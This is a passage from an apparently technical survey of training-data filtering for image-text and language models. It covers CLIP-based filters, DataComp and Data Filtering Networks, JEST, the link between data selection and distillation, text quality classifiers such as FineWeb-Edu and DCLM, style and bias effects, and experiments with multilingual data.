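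The right remedy depends on the cause. Nicolicioiu and colleagues suggest filtering some subgroups less strictly to preserve diversity. That would help where the filter rejects accurate captions. Where the captions are poor, it would mostly let in more bad data, and curators would need to write better captions instead. For non-English captions, curators could also use a multilingual filter model, as LAION did. In a small check in *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025), a multilingual version of CLIP gave higher scores to captions that named culturally specific things, such as paella, than to generic ones.

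Hong and colleagues argue that unequal pass rates matter whatever their cause, because a model trained on the filtered data gets less data about some groups. They are right about the data, but they did not train a model on it to measure the effect. A fall in the share of female-labelled faces from 41% to 38% might have no noticeable effect on the model, while losing four out of five non-English captions seems much more likely to have one. Measuring these effects requires training models on differently filtered versions of the same pool.

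## Data Filtering Networks: a better model is not always a better filter

Gadre and colleagues designed the DataComp benchmark for this kind of experiment. Unlike most machine-learning benchmarks, which fix the data and compare models, DataComp fixes the training code and computing budget so that researchers compete on the data. In its filtering track, they choose a subset of CommonPool, train a new CLIP model on it with the standard code, and run the model on 38 tests without any prior training on them. The tests range from recognising everyday objects to classifying satellite images and tissue samples.

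The budget counts every pair the model trains on, including repeats. If a filter keeps 30% of the pool, the model trains on each kept pair about three times, which trades variety for quality. The benchmark comes in four sizes, with pools of 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs. A run takes four hours on one data-centre graphics card at the smallest size and about 40,000 card-hours at the largest. Filters ranked similarly at different sizes (the rank correlations lay between 0.71 and 0.90), so researchers can test an idea at a small size first.

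At the largest size, a model trained on data from the team's best filter reached 79.2% on ImageNet, 2.8 points more than with the CLIP score alone and 6.9 more than with no filter. It also beat OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size by 3.7 points with the same amount of training. But the filter was partly built around ImageNet. Besides using the CLIP score, it sorted the pictures into 100,000 clusters by their CLIP vectors and kept only the clusters nearest to ImageNet's training pictures. The DataComp team had removed near-copies of the test pictures from the pool so that a model couldn't memorise the answers, but a filter could still favour the kinds of picture that a test contains.

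### Recognising images and choosing data

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Madappally Jose and colleagues (2023) used DataComp to find out what makes a good filter model. To judge each filter, they used it to filter the pool of 128 million pairs, trained a standard CLIP model on the result, and measured that model's accuracy.

As open CLIP models improved on ImageNet, Fang and colleagues tested whether replacing OpenAI's CLIP with a better model would improve filtering. They compared CLIP models that differed in training data and length of training, and found no correlation between a model's ImageNet accuracy and that of the model trained on the data it filtered. One model with 30% lower ImageNet performance than OpenAI's CLIP was just as good a filter. The researchers had raised the hope of repeating the step, with each model filtering the data for a better one, but they concluded that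 this would not work. They inferred this from the missing correlation and did not run the loop for several rounds.

On ImageNet, a model compares one picture with a list of category names and is right if the true name scores highest. Filtering instead requires comparing scores from different image-caption pairs. The Great Sphinx caption's score of 0.25 is enough to identify the picture if every other caption scores lower, but a filter with a threshold of 0.28 removes the pair. A filter also has to give a low score to a pair when the picture's only caption is wrong, which ImageNet doesn't test.

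How well a filter worked depended much more on its training data than on its accuracy. Fang and colleagues took 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M (CC12M), a fairly clean public dataset, and replaced a growing share of them with raw web data. The filter's own ImageNet accuracy fell steadily as that share grew, but this drop didn't reflect most of the decline in its filtering. Once they had replaced just a small portion, the data it chose was only slightly better than unfiltered data.

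A likely reason is that contrastive training pushes up the score of every pair in the training data. If that data includes hotel photographs captioned with advertising, the model learns to score such pairs highly, even though a filter should reject them. The model can still learn what a dog looks like from the clean pairs. Fang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Text filters may have a similar weakness, since *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found them highly sensitive to wrong labels in their training data.

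Fang and colleagues also compared several types of filter on the same pool. The picture classifiers in the table ignore the caption and predict whether a picture comes from a good dataset or from the raw web. M3AE is trained to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures and captions, and its filter keeps the pairs that it reconstructs well.

| Filter | Clean data used to train it | Successor's ImageNet accuracy | Successor's average on 38 tests |
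|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 17.6% | 0.258 |
| Picture classifier (ResNet-34) | ImageNet | 24.2% | 0.292 |
| Picture classifier (OpenAI CLIP vectors) | ImageNet | 26.6% | 0.295 |
| Picture classifier (ResNet-34) | CC12M | 20.3% | 0.257 |
| Picture classifier (OpenAI CLIP vectors) | CC12M | 21.8% | 0.276 |
| M3AE | CC12M | 23.7% | 0.297 |
| CLIP | CC12M | 28.9% | 0.335 |

The CLIP model trained on CC12M came first on both measures. It had learned from about 12 million pairs, compared with 400 million for OpenAI's CLIP. Yet when OpenAI's model of the same size filtered the same pool, the model trained on the filtered data reached 28.5%, practically the same as with the CC12M filter. Filtering with one of the picture classifiers raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 20.3% but did not improve the 38-test average, so whether a filter seems to work can depend on the test.

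### Spending clean data on the filter

Fang and colleagues built their best filter by starting from OpenAI's weights and training a small CLIP model on 357 million private image-text pairs whose captions people had verified. They then tuned it on the training sets of ImageNet and two collections of captioned photographs, COCO and Flickr30k. The filter kept the top 15% of DataComp's largest pool, and they named the resulting set of about 2 billion pairs DFN-2B.

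A model trained on DFN-2B with DataComp's standard budget reached 81.4% on ImageNet, 2.2 points more than with the DataComp team's best dataset. Training the filter took less than a fiftieth of the compute used to train the final model.

The average over all 38 tests rose much less, from 0.663 to 0.669. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), which describes another DataComp filter, reports results from at least ten models for each filter setting, and the 38-test average varied between runs on the same data with a standard deviation of about 0.003. Those runs were much smaller, so the variation may not be exactly the same here, but a gap of 0.006 between two single runs is weak evidence of a general improvement.

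Fang and colleagues also tried adding the 357 million verified pairs to the final model's training data. When they combined the pairs with web data filtered by OpenAI's CLIP, the model reached 77.4%, compared with 81.4% for a model trained on DFN-2B alone. Adding the same pairs to DFN-2B made almost no difference (81.3%).

The 4-point gap overstates the benefit of using the verified pairs to train the filter, because that filter was also tuned on ImageNet. Data Filtering Networks reports a fairer comparison, with an untuned filter and a smaller final model. The final model scored 70.6% when the verified pairs went into its own training data and 72.9% when they were used to train the filter. Its average over 38 tests also rose, from 0.596 to 0.612. The clean data therefore helped more in the filter, but by less than 4 points. A plausible reason is that the filter can apply what it learned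 from 357 million pairs to billions of others, which makes the final model's training data more varied.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports similar evidence for text. In one experiment, a model trained on filtered documents scored 53.8% on a set of science questions, while a model trained directly on the filter's good examples scored 50.1%.

The private data seems to have helped DFN-2B. Shechter and Carmon (2025) rebuilt the filter with only public data in *Filter Like You Test*. On the 128-million-pair pool, the rebuilt version reached 34.2% on ImageNet, compared with 36.7% for the original. Some of the difference may come from an imperfect reconstruction.

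### Filters tuned to the tests

Tuning the filter on ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30k makes it select web data that resembles those datasets, all three of which are among DataComp's 38 tests. For the smaller final model, tuning the filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.9% to 76.2% but lowered the 38-test average from 0.612 to 0.609.

Scores on some other tests must therefore have fallen. Ten of the tests are ImageNet, six variants of it, and three retrieval tests that include COCO and Flickr30k. The averages that Fang and colleagues report for these groups all rose. Subtracting these groups from the overall results shows that scores on the other 28 tests fell by about 1.2 points on average. In a run with a tenth as much training, scores on the same 28 tests rose by about 0.3 points, so the loss may not be general. In both runs, though, most of the improvement was on tests that resemble the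 tuning data.

Tuning the filter still narrows the final model less than training that model directly on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues compared the two approaches on ObjectNet, which tests models on photographs of household objects in unusual positions.

| Use of ImageNet's training set | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 51.1% |
| To tune the filter | 67.8% | 53.6% |
| To train the final model | 75.7% | 50.9% |

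The tuned filter improved both scores, probably because it still drew on varied web pictures. But ObjectNet also tests recognition of common objects, so it doesn't show how the tuned filter affects other kinds of data, such as the non-English captions whose removal Hong and colleagues measured.

Later entrants explicitly used the tests' training sets to weight their data. *The Devil is in the Details* used those of 22 tests to decide how much weight to give each kind of data. Shechter and Carmon trained a scoring model that assigns weights to a batch of web pairs. A second model takes one training step on the weighted batch. They then measure the second model's error on examples from a test's training set, such as ImageNet's, and adjust the scoring model so that its weights would have made the error smaller.

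They combined this method with scores from other filters and with a sampling step that repeats favoured pairs up to 56 times. The sampling step raised ImageNet accuracy from 35.9% to 40.1%, but raised the average across 38 tests only from 0.371 to 0.375.

Choosing data for a known purpose is reasonable, and someone who needs an object recogniser should do it. The ImageNet score then measures how well the filter serves that purpose and is no longer independent evidence that the filter picks good data in general.

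### When a better model is a better filter

*Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which a model's accuracy does predict its value as a selector. The paper's method, JEST, selects data while a model is training. At every step it keeps only part, such as a fifth, of a large batch of image-text pairs from the web. It chooses them by comparing the model being trained, called the learner, with a reference model already trained on a small, clean dataset.

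A model's loss on a pair measures how badly it does at matching the picture with the caption. Selecting pairs with a high learner loss finds material that the learner hasn't mastered, but also a lot of junk. Selecting pairs with a low reference loss finds clean material, but much of it may be familiar already. JEST combines the two:

score = learner's loss − reference model's loss

A photograph of a rare bird, correctly captioned with its species name, might have a loss of 4 for the learner and 1 for the reference model, so the pair scores 3. A junk pair with a loss of 5 for both models scores 0, and an easy picture of a dog, with losses of 0.5 and 0.4, scores 0.1. JEST would favour the bird. In contrastive training, a pair's loss also depends on the other pairs in the batch, so JEST builds each batch in 16 rounds and scores the candidates against the pairs already chosen. JEST matched a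 leading model with up to 13 times fewer training steps.

Evans and colleagues trained reference models on four subsets of one web collection, from about a billion loosely filtered pairs to 100 million strictly filtered ones. The stricter the filtering, the worse the reference model did on the tests and the better it was at selecting data, which agrees with Fang and colleagues. JEST improved the learner by 0.3% over random selection with the loosest subset and by 2.7% with the strictest.

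Evans and colleagues then kept the strictest subset and varied only how long the reference model trained on it. More accurate reference models also selected better data, until the gains levelled off after about ten passes through the subset. They attribute most of the earlier mismatch to dataset size, because strict filtering leaves too little data to train an accurate model.

This probably also explains the missing correlation in *Data Filtering Networks*, since that comparison mixed models with different training data. Some of the paper's other results support this explanation, because standard improvements such as varying the training pictures and training for longer made the filter somewhat better when the clean data stayed the same. A developer who wants to use a newer model as a filter therefore needs to know what data it was trained on, which its benchmark scores don't show.

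### Is selection a form of distillation?

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, usually so that a small model can do the work of a large one. Fang and colleagues argue that their filters do not perform distillation, because the successors outperform the filters. They are right in the narrow sense that the successor learns to match pictures with captions that people wrote and is never given the filter's scores.

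But a successor can outperform its filter and still lack whatever the filter removed. The final model was larger than the filter and could also learn from information in the captions that the filter never had. Nicolicioiu and colleagues cite evidence that OpenAI's CLIP does worse on recent data than on older data. If it also gives recent pictures lower scores, its successor will train on fewer of them, and a higher ImageNet score would not reveal the gap.

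Keep-or-drop decisions can also carry a lot of information. When a filter keeps 15% of a pool, each decision carries at most 0.61 bits, or nearly a gigabyte in total over 12.8 billion pairs. Most of this information is probably unremarkable, such as the rejection of file names.

Udandarao, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models*, showed mathematically how selection can amount to distillation. Let p be the probability that a reference model gives to a picture's real caption, among all the captions in the batch, and let q be the student's probability for the same caption. The student's ordinary training loss on the pair is −log q. If the curator samples pairs in proportion to p, the student's expected loss over the dataset is proportional to

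Σ p · (−log q)

Ordinary distillation uses nearly the same formula, but for each picture it sums −p log q over every caption in the batch, including the wrong ones. Selection keeps only the term for the real caption. A pair to which the reference model assigns a probability of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1, so the reference model's judgement influences the student's training. The exact equality doesn't hold for the filter behind DFN-2B, which kept or dropped pairs at a fixed threshold. This effectively replaces p with 1 or 0, but the filter still determines which pairs get the 1.

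Udandarao and colleagues then found that small models trained on selected data beat those trained by ordinary distillation on most of 27 tests. They did worse on 4, including tests of car models and textures, possibly because the selection had removed useful data. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, which suggests that the methods pass on partly different information.

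The same derivation shows that selecting data with JEST's score amounts to distillation concentrated on the pairs that are hard for the student. JEST's students also outperform their reference models on many tests. Selection can therefore be a form of distillation even when the student is better than the reference model, so the argument in *Data Filtering Networks* fails.

It remains unclear how much of the benefit comes from the filter's earlier training, a problem that *BLISS* (2025) also raises for language models. Nicolicioiu and colleagues avoided this problem by having a new CLIP model filter its own training data. The model first trains on the whole pool, then scores every pair and gives the top 30% or 40% double weight in the next round. The other pairs stay in the pool, so the model can still select them after more training.

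On a pool of 11.5 million pairs, this worked better than training on everything and better than using OpenAI's CLIP as the filter, so some of the benefit of filtering comes from the selection itself, without help from an outside model. Within a run, the model also became a better filter as it became more accurate. This partly supports the hope for a self-improving loop, at least at this small scale and with the whole pool always mixed back in.

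### Do stronger language models choose better data?

For image data, Udandarao and colleagues found that a larger reference model helped up to a point. Each of their three student models did best with a reference model two or three sizes larger than itself. Earlier studies they cite had found that larger reference models could make results worse.

The size of the selecting model had a mixed effect in language models too. *InstructDiff* (2026) compared ways to choose training examples for a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was then tested on mathematics. Random examples gave an average score of 25.8, while examples chosen with the 7-billion-parameter model itself gave 31.6. Examples chosen with a 0.5-billion-parameter model gave 28.4, slightly better than the 27.6 from a model three times its size. *AttentionInfluence* (2025) found a modest advantage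 for larger selectors. A 7-billion-parameter model chose more varied documents than a 1.3-billion-parameter one, and the model trained on them did better in the middle and later stages of training.

Other studies found little benefit from using larger models to select data. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared selectors with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters from several model families and concluded that a larger one was not crucial. Llama 2 7B was unusually good at the task, while the closely related Llama 2 13B was unusually bad. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), small models selected data for a larger one without loss until their training compute fell to a quarter of the larger model's.

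Some of these results may be similar because the selectors largely agree. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) trained small raters to imitate the judgements of Gemma, Mistral and Llama, three families of language models. The raters imitating Gemma gave the highest scores and those imitating Llama the lowest, but they ranked documents in almost the same order (correlations above 0.87). A filter that keeps the top 10% uses only the order, so it would choose similar text with any of the three.

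How a model scores documents can matter more than its size. *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (2024) compared asking a language model whether a document was good training material with measuring how well a model could predict the document's words. The two scores were uncorrelated, and asking gave better training data even when the models were the same size.

A capable filter can also introduce new biases. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) used DataComp to test a filter based on a language model that can read images. Models trained on the data it selected improved more at matching pictures with captions than at classifying objects. The researchers suspect that the filter favours fluent captions. Such a filter might keep the well-written sentence about Rosa, but also a well-written caption that doesn't fit its picture.

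The best data also depends on the successor model. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) compared training on reasoning examples to which a model assigns high probability with training on low-probability ones. High-probability examples worked better early in training, especially for small models, but with longer training, models of 7 and 8 billion parameters did better on most tasks with low-probability examples. A developer who compares filters in short runs on small models could therefore choose the wrong filter for a large successor.

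## Quality classifiers for language-model text

Quality classifiers are the closest equivalent of CLIP filtering for language-model training data. Because there is no picture to check a web page's text against, developers first have to define good text, either by collecting examples or by describing it to a large language model that then rates documents.

### From upvoted links to a model's ratings

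OpenAI collected examples for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the team trained a simple classifier to tell curated text from raw Common Crawl pages. The curated text came from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Instead of setting a fixed threshold, the team drew a random number for each document, which gave low scorers a small chance of getting in. The published rule works out as:

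chance of keeping a document = (2 − score)⁻⁹

A document that scored 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, compared with 2.6% for a score of 0.5 and 0.2% for a score of 0. A fixed threshold like LAION's rejects everything that scores below it.

Researchers later tested GPT-3's filter on articles from US high school newspapers. It was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its ratings did not match factual accuracy or literary acclaim. CLIP similarly gave lower scores to photographs from poor homes, but every picture in that test had the same kind of label. The newspaper articles differed in their writing, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in quality.

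Meta used its previous model, Llama 2, to help select training data for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), staff wrote down their quality requirements and prompted the chat version of Llama 2 to label whether web documents met them. They then trained a much smaller model, DistilRoberta, on these labels and used it to score the documents. Meta also trained classifiers on Llama 2's annotations to find pages with code and mathematical reasoning, and used another classifier based on Llama 2 to rank non-English documents.

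Llama 2 thus helped select its successor's training data. Unlike CLIP, it could follow written instructions, so Meta could change the definition of quality without retraining the model. But the report's section on web data doesn't give the wording of the instructions or the share of documents that passed.

### How FineWeb-Edu selects text

The company Hugging Face used the same method to build its public dataset FineWeb-Edu, and documented it much more fully. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the team started with FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of web text already cleaned using simple rules. They had Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter chat model rate 460,000 of the pages for educational value, from 0 to 5, adding points one at a time. A page gets its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, and a third if it suits school use and introduces key concepts from the curriculum.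 The team told the model to think of grade-school and middle-school pupils so that it wouldn't favour technical pages such as summaries of research papers.

The team then trained a small model to predict the ratings. An existing embedding model with 110 million parameters turns a page into a vector, and a linear formula fitted to 410,000 of the ratings turns the vector into a score. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips.

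The team rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept every page with a 3 or higher. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than 9% of the pool. A stricter or looser threshold gave a worse balance between performance on knowledge tests and on common-sense tests.

The model trained on the selected text did better on school-type questions. The team trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each, one on text from FineWeb and the other on text from FineWeb-Edu. Filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

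On 50,000 pages held back from training, the small model's keep-or-drop decisions reached an F1 score of 82%. (F1 combines the share of kept pages that were worth keeping with the share of pages worth keeping that were kept.) Its exact ratings are much less reliable. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes an Arabic model, cites an F1 of 50% for them, averaged over the rating levels. Both figures measure agreement with Llama 3, whose ratings the team treated as correct. A small model that matched those ratings perfectly would also repeat any consistent errors in them, such as overrating some kind of page.

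The filter also changed the mix of topics. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. In the team's tests, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted text from Wikipedia, academic papers and program code better than one trained on FineWeb. It was worse at predicting text from ordinary web pages, Reddit, the message board 4chan and tweets in African American English.

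Unlike Hong and colleagues' audit of CLIP filtering, this comparison shows an effect on the model trained on the filtered data. But the results on tweets do not prove a bias against a dialect, because the FineWeb-Edu model did worse on several kinds of informal writing. A fair test would compare tweets in African American English with equally informal tweets in other varieties of English.

### Competing definitions of good text

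*DataComp-LM* (2024), or DCLM, applies DataComp's idea to text by fixing the training code and comparing filters. Models trained on pages cleaned only with simple rules averaged 27.5 on its core tests. Asking a language model whether each document was helpful raised this to 28.6, and keeping the documents that a small model predicted best raised it to 29.0. A fastText classifier, which is simple and fast, did best with 30.2. The ranking was reversed for images, where Fang and colleagues found that classifiers trained to tell good pictures from web pictures did worse than CLIP, perhaps because they ignored the captions.

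The choice of good examples mattered more than the type of filter. In larger runs, training the classifier with Wikipedia as the good examples gave a score of 35.7, and using a mixture like GPT-3's gave 37.5. The highest score, 41.0, came from combining popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers. Language models therefore influenced this filter as well, although none of them rated web pages for it.

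The filter may have succeeded because explanations and answers resemble the tests. The DCLM team checked whether it had simply kept pages containing the test questions. Scores did not fall after they removed the matching passages for MMLU and for HellaSwag, a common-sense test. Leaked questions therefore don't explain the scores on these two tests, but a filter can still favour the tests' style and subjects, as DataComp's ImageNet-based filters did.

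Adding Wikipedia, books and other curated sources to the filtered web text lowered the average from 31.1 to 29.9, although the same sources improved three less strictly filtered datasets. Similarly, Fang and colleagues found that adding verified image-text pairs to well-filtered data made almost no difference.

Each definition also misses much of the text that the others rate as good. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes a dataset by the chip company Nvidia, reports that the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers each found only about 10% of the high-quality tokens. That figure depends on Nvidia's definition of high quality, since no independent standard exists. Nvidia combined three classifiers and gave each document the highest of its three scores, so a page needs to match only one definition to score well.

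As with CLIP, thresholds for text quality scores are not interchangeable between models. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, a threshold of 3 kept more text with ratings based on Gemma than with ratings based on the other models, so curators who replace the rating model but keep the threshold will change the size of their dataset.

### Why the classifier prefers unusual text

A classifier trained on good examples does not select exactly the web pages most like them, and *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* shows mathematically why.

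Suppose the training data contains equal numbers of documents from the good set and the pool. Let g be the probability of drawing a particular document x from the good set, and p the probability of drawing it from the pool. Whenever x turns up in training, the chance that it came from the good set is:

s = g / (g + p)

An ideal classifier gives exactly this score. Dividing the top and bottom by p, and writing r for the ratio g / p, gives:

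s = r / (r + 1)

The score increases with r, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by r. A document scores high if it is much more common in the good set than in the pool, even if it is rare in both.

Here are two invented documents, with invented frequencies per million.

| Document | In the good set | In the pool | Ratio r | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on mending a bicycle tyre | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
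| Worked answer to a school physics question | 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.91 |

The bicycle advice is three times as common in the good set as the physics answer, but the physics answer scores higher because the web has so little text like it. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would drop the bicycle advice, making the successor worse at predicting that kind of text.

The researchers found this effect in real data. They trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with several good sets. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science test. But as the filter became stricter, the models' predictions of the good set usually improved at first and then got worse. With two of the good sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the good set worse than models trained on the unfiltered pool.

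To explain this, the researchers divided one good set, KnowledgePile, into ten parts by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, the model predicted the highest-scoring part steadily better and the lowest-scoring part much worse. The highest-scoring part was also closest in content to the science questions. Test scores could therefore rise while predictions of the whole good set got worse, because the decline was in the parts that mattered least for the test. When the researchers used ARC-Easy itself as the good set, both measures improved.

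They also tried a method that samples web text to match the good set as a whole. When they used OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, as the good set, training on the sampled text led to better predictions of OpenOrca but lower test scores than training on the classifier's selection.

In theory, CLIP's score reflects a ratio too. CLIP learned by distinguishing real image-caption pairs from mismatched ones, so an ideal version would score a caption by how much more likely it is with this picture than with a random one. This lowers the scores of captions that would suit any picture, whereas a text classifier lowers the scores of whole kinds of writing that are common on the web, even when an individual page is good.

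The derivation fits the filters of GPT-3 and DCLM, which were trained to separate good examples from the pool. It doesn't directly cover FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier predicts ratings. Real classifiers also learn accidental differences between the good examples and the pool. OpenOrca's texts were shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on them gave shorter pages higher scores until the researchers used shorter web texts as the negative examples.

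The researchers then tested whether the scores measure general quality. If they did, training on high-scoring text should also help a model predict low-scoring text. A similar pattern appeared when the researchers damaged documents by shuffling their words. Models trained on less damaged collections usually predicted badly damaged text better than models trained on badly damaged text did. Classifier scores showed no such pattern, and text with middling scores worked better in this comparison than the top 5%. The researchers conclude that the scores mostly capture style and subject.

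### The same facts in a different style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested the effect of style directly. They took 100,000 documents from FineWeb and had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite each one like a Wikipedia article. They told it to keep every fact, add none and stay within 10% of the original length. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two classifiers from the Nemotron-CC project, which imitate the ratings of other language models.

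| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, restyled | Documents that newly pass at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC (Mixtral ratings) | 1.17 | 1.60 | 7% |
| Nemotron-CC (Nemotron-4 ratings) | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its detailed results give 6%. FineWeb-Edu normally keeps less than 9% of its pool, measured in tokens, so letting in another 6 of every 100 documents could increase the dataset by more than half.

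One document, a cheerful first-person review of a chocolate and rose tea, originally scored 0.52. The restyled version, which reports that "a user recently prepared a cup of tea", scored 2.76, enough to pass once rounded to 3. A classroom activity about binary code, which was already educational, scored 4.17 before restyling and 4.15 after.

Some of the increase may be deserved. FineWeb-Edu's instructions reward coherent writing and mark down disorganised pages, so a tidier page should score somewhat higher even with the same facts. The rewriting model may also have added or dropped information despite its instructions. But neither possibility explains why a tea review should score so close to a school text.

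CLIP also gives higher scores to plain descriptions, and Birhane and colleagues' invented captions showed that wording can reverse its decisions. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz measured how often rewording reverses a text classifier's decisions, although only for one kind of rewriting. They warn that people could restyle harmful or misleading material to get it past the filter and into training data. CLIP can at least detect when a caption contradicts its picture, but a text classifier has no such check, so a false statement in the style of an encyclopaedia may score as well as a true one.

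Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students rate each of 100 documents using the FineWeb-Edu instructions. On average, the students' scores were 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. This suggests that the small classifiers score documents too high at least partly because the large models they imitate do.

The gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. The sample was spread evenly over the language model's ratings and drawn from the documents whose classifier scores had changed most after restyling. High ratings are rare on the web, so an even spread overrepresents them, and some will be high by mistake. A uniform gap would also do little harm, since curators could raise the threshold to compensate. The harm comes from overrating some styles more than others, which can't be detected from an average over all documents.

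### Filters for offensive text

Developers use other filters to remove toxic or sexual text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four of these filters, two word lists and two classifiers, on English sentences from Common Crawl. It also tested three guardrails, which are models that check the prompts a finished system receives and the answers it gives.

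Hong and colleagues found that CLIP filtering discarded captions with LGBTQ+ words unusually often. The text audit's results look similar at first. A list of sexual words used to clean C4, a well-known web dataset, flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4% of sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. All three guardrails showed gaps in the same direction.

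The other three pretraining filters did not show this gap. The toxicity classifier from the Dolma dataset flagged 20.5% of the transgender sentences and 23.0% of the cisgender ones, and a list of slurs also flagged the transgender sentences slightly less often. Among the pretraining filters, the gap comes almost entirely from the fourth, a word list. This gap is easier to trace and fix than CLIP's because anyone can read the list and remove a word.

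These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are not pass rates. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group, 8 of them because of the word list, and 100 of 1,000 sentences about another group, 50 of them because of the list. The list accounts for 80% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 50% of those about the second, but it removes only 0.8% of all sentences about the first group, compared with 5% for the second. The audit shows which filter is responsible for the flags, but not which group loses more text overall.

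Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The Dolma classifier had flagged one of these, a practical description of how to examine warts. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the error rate on typical web text may be lower.

### What developers disclose

Several developers of open-weight models also describe their text filters. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, describes a classifier trained on 500,000 documents that a larger model had labelled as low, medium or high quality. The classifier reached an F1 of 75%, again measured against a model's labels.

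*MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a way to choose the good examples with less compute. The developers add candidate text to the last steps of training a nearly finished model and measure how much the model improves. Meta used a similar method to judge small datasets for Llama 3. Both methods directly test the data's effect on a model, but only for abilities the chosen tests cover.

People also check classifiers by reading some of the documents. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) examined each classifier's 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring samples, and the documents whose rank differed most between classifiers. Such checks catch a badly flawed classifier, but they reveal less about pages near the threshold, where a small difference in style can determine whether a page is kept.

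Some developers also rely on a quality filter to remove toxic text. The developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model, did not run their toxicity filter on FineWeb-Edu. They reasoned in *Apertus* (2025) that the educational instructions had already filtered the data. Educational pages probably do contain less abuse than the average web page, but LAION's experience is a reason to check, since a high CLIP score did not mean that a picture was safe. Apertus also shows that one model's judgement can influence later models through data selection. Llama 2 helped select the data for Llama 3, and Apertus's developers used text chosen by a classifier that imitates Llama 3.

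These accounts do not cover how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google filter text for their closed models in 2026. FineWeb is easier to audit because both the full pool and the selected pages are public, so anyone can compute pass rates for it, as Hong and colleagues did for CommonPool. To audit a closed model's filter, outsiders would need at least the rating instructions, the threshold and a random sample of rejected documents with their scores.

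## Experiments that loosen or remove the filter

Whether a successor model needed the data that a filter removed depends on what researchers test and how much computing power they use for training.

### English captions and the rest of the world

Many curators of image-text data keep mostly English captions, either with an explicit rule or indirectly by filtering with CLIP, which favours English captions. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the explicit rule in *No Filter*. They trained SigLIP models, which work like CLIP but use a different loss, on data from WebLI, Google's collection of web images and captions.

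The team made three versions of the data. The first had only pairs with English captions, the second had pairs in all languages, and the third had the same pictures as the second, with every non-English caption machine-translated into English. The team trained three models on each version to see how much the results varied by chance, and each model trained on 10 billion pairs.

| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
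|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Finding the right caption for a COCO photograph | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| Naming landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Naming household objects from 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Guessing the country of a photograph | 23.2% | 37.1% | 36.5% |

A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO scores would choose the English data. The model trained on that data labelled the Milad Tower in Iran as Canada's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral as a basilica in Montreal.

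Without translation, the gain on household objects was too small to distinguish from chance. The object names in that test are in English, which puts a multilingual model at a disadvantage. The country test avoids this problem because it uses only the image encoder. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the encoder's vectors with at most 25 labelled photographs per country. Both models trained on all languages did far better than the English-only one, so the encoder had learned something from the foreign pairs about how places look.

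English-only training also widened the accuracy gap between rich and poor homes. The English-only model correctly identified 62.4% of the household objects from the richest group and 29.9% from the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. The gap was 27.4 points for the model trained on translated captions from all languages.

These differences didn't show up on Crossmodal-3600 either, although it was designed for many languages. It has pictures from 36 language regions, with captions by native speakers. The three kinds of model did about equally well when Pouget and colleagues tested them with the English captions or with English translations of the others. The team looked through the pictures and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of the non-Western ones. Of the 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 showed cars.

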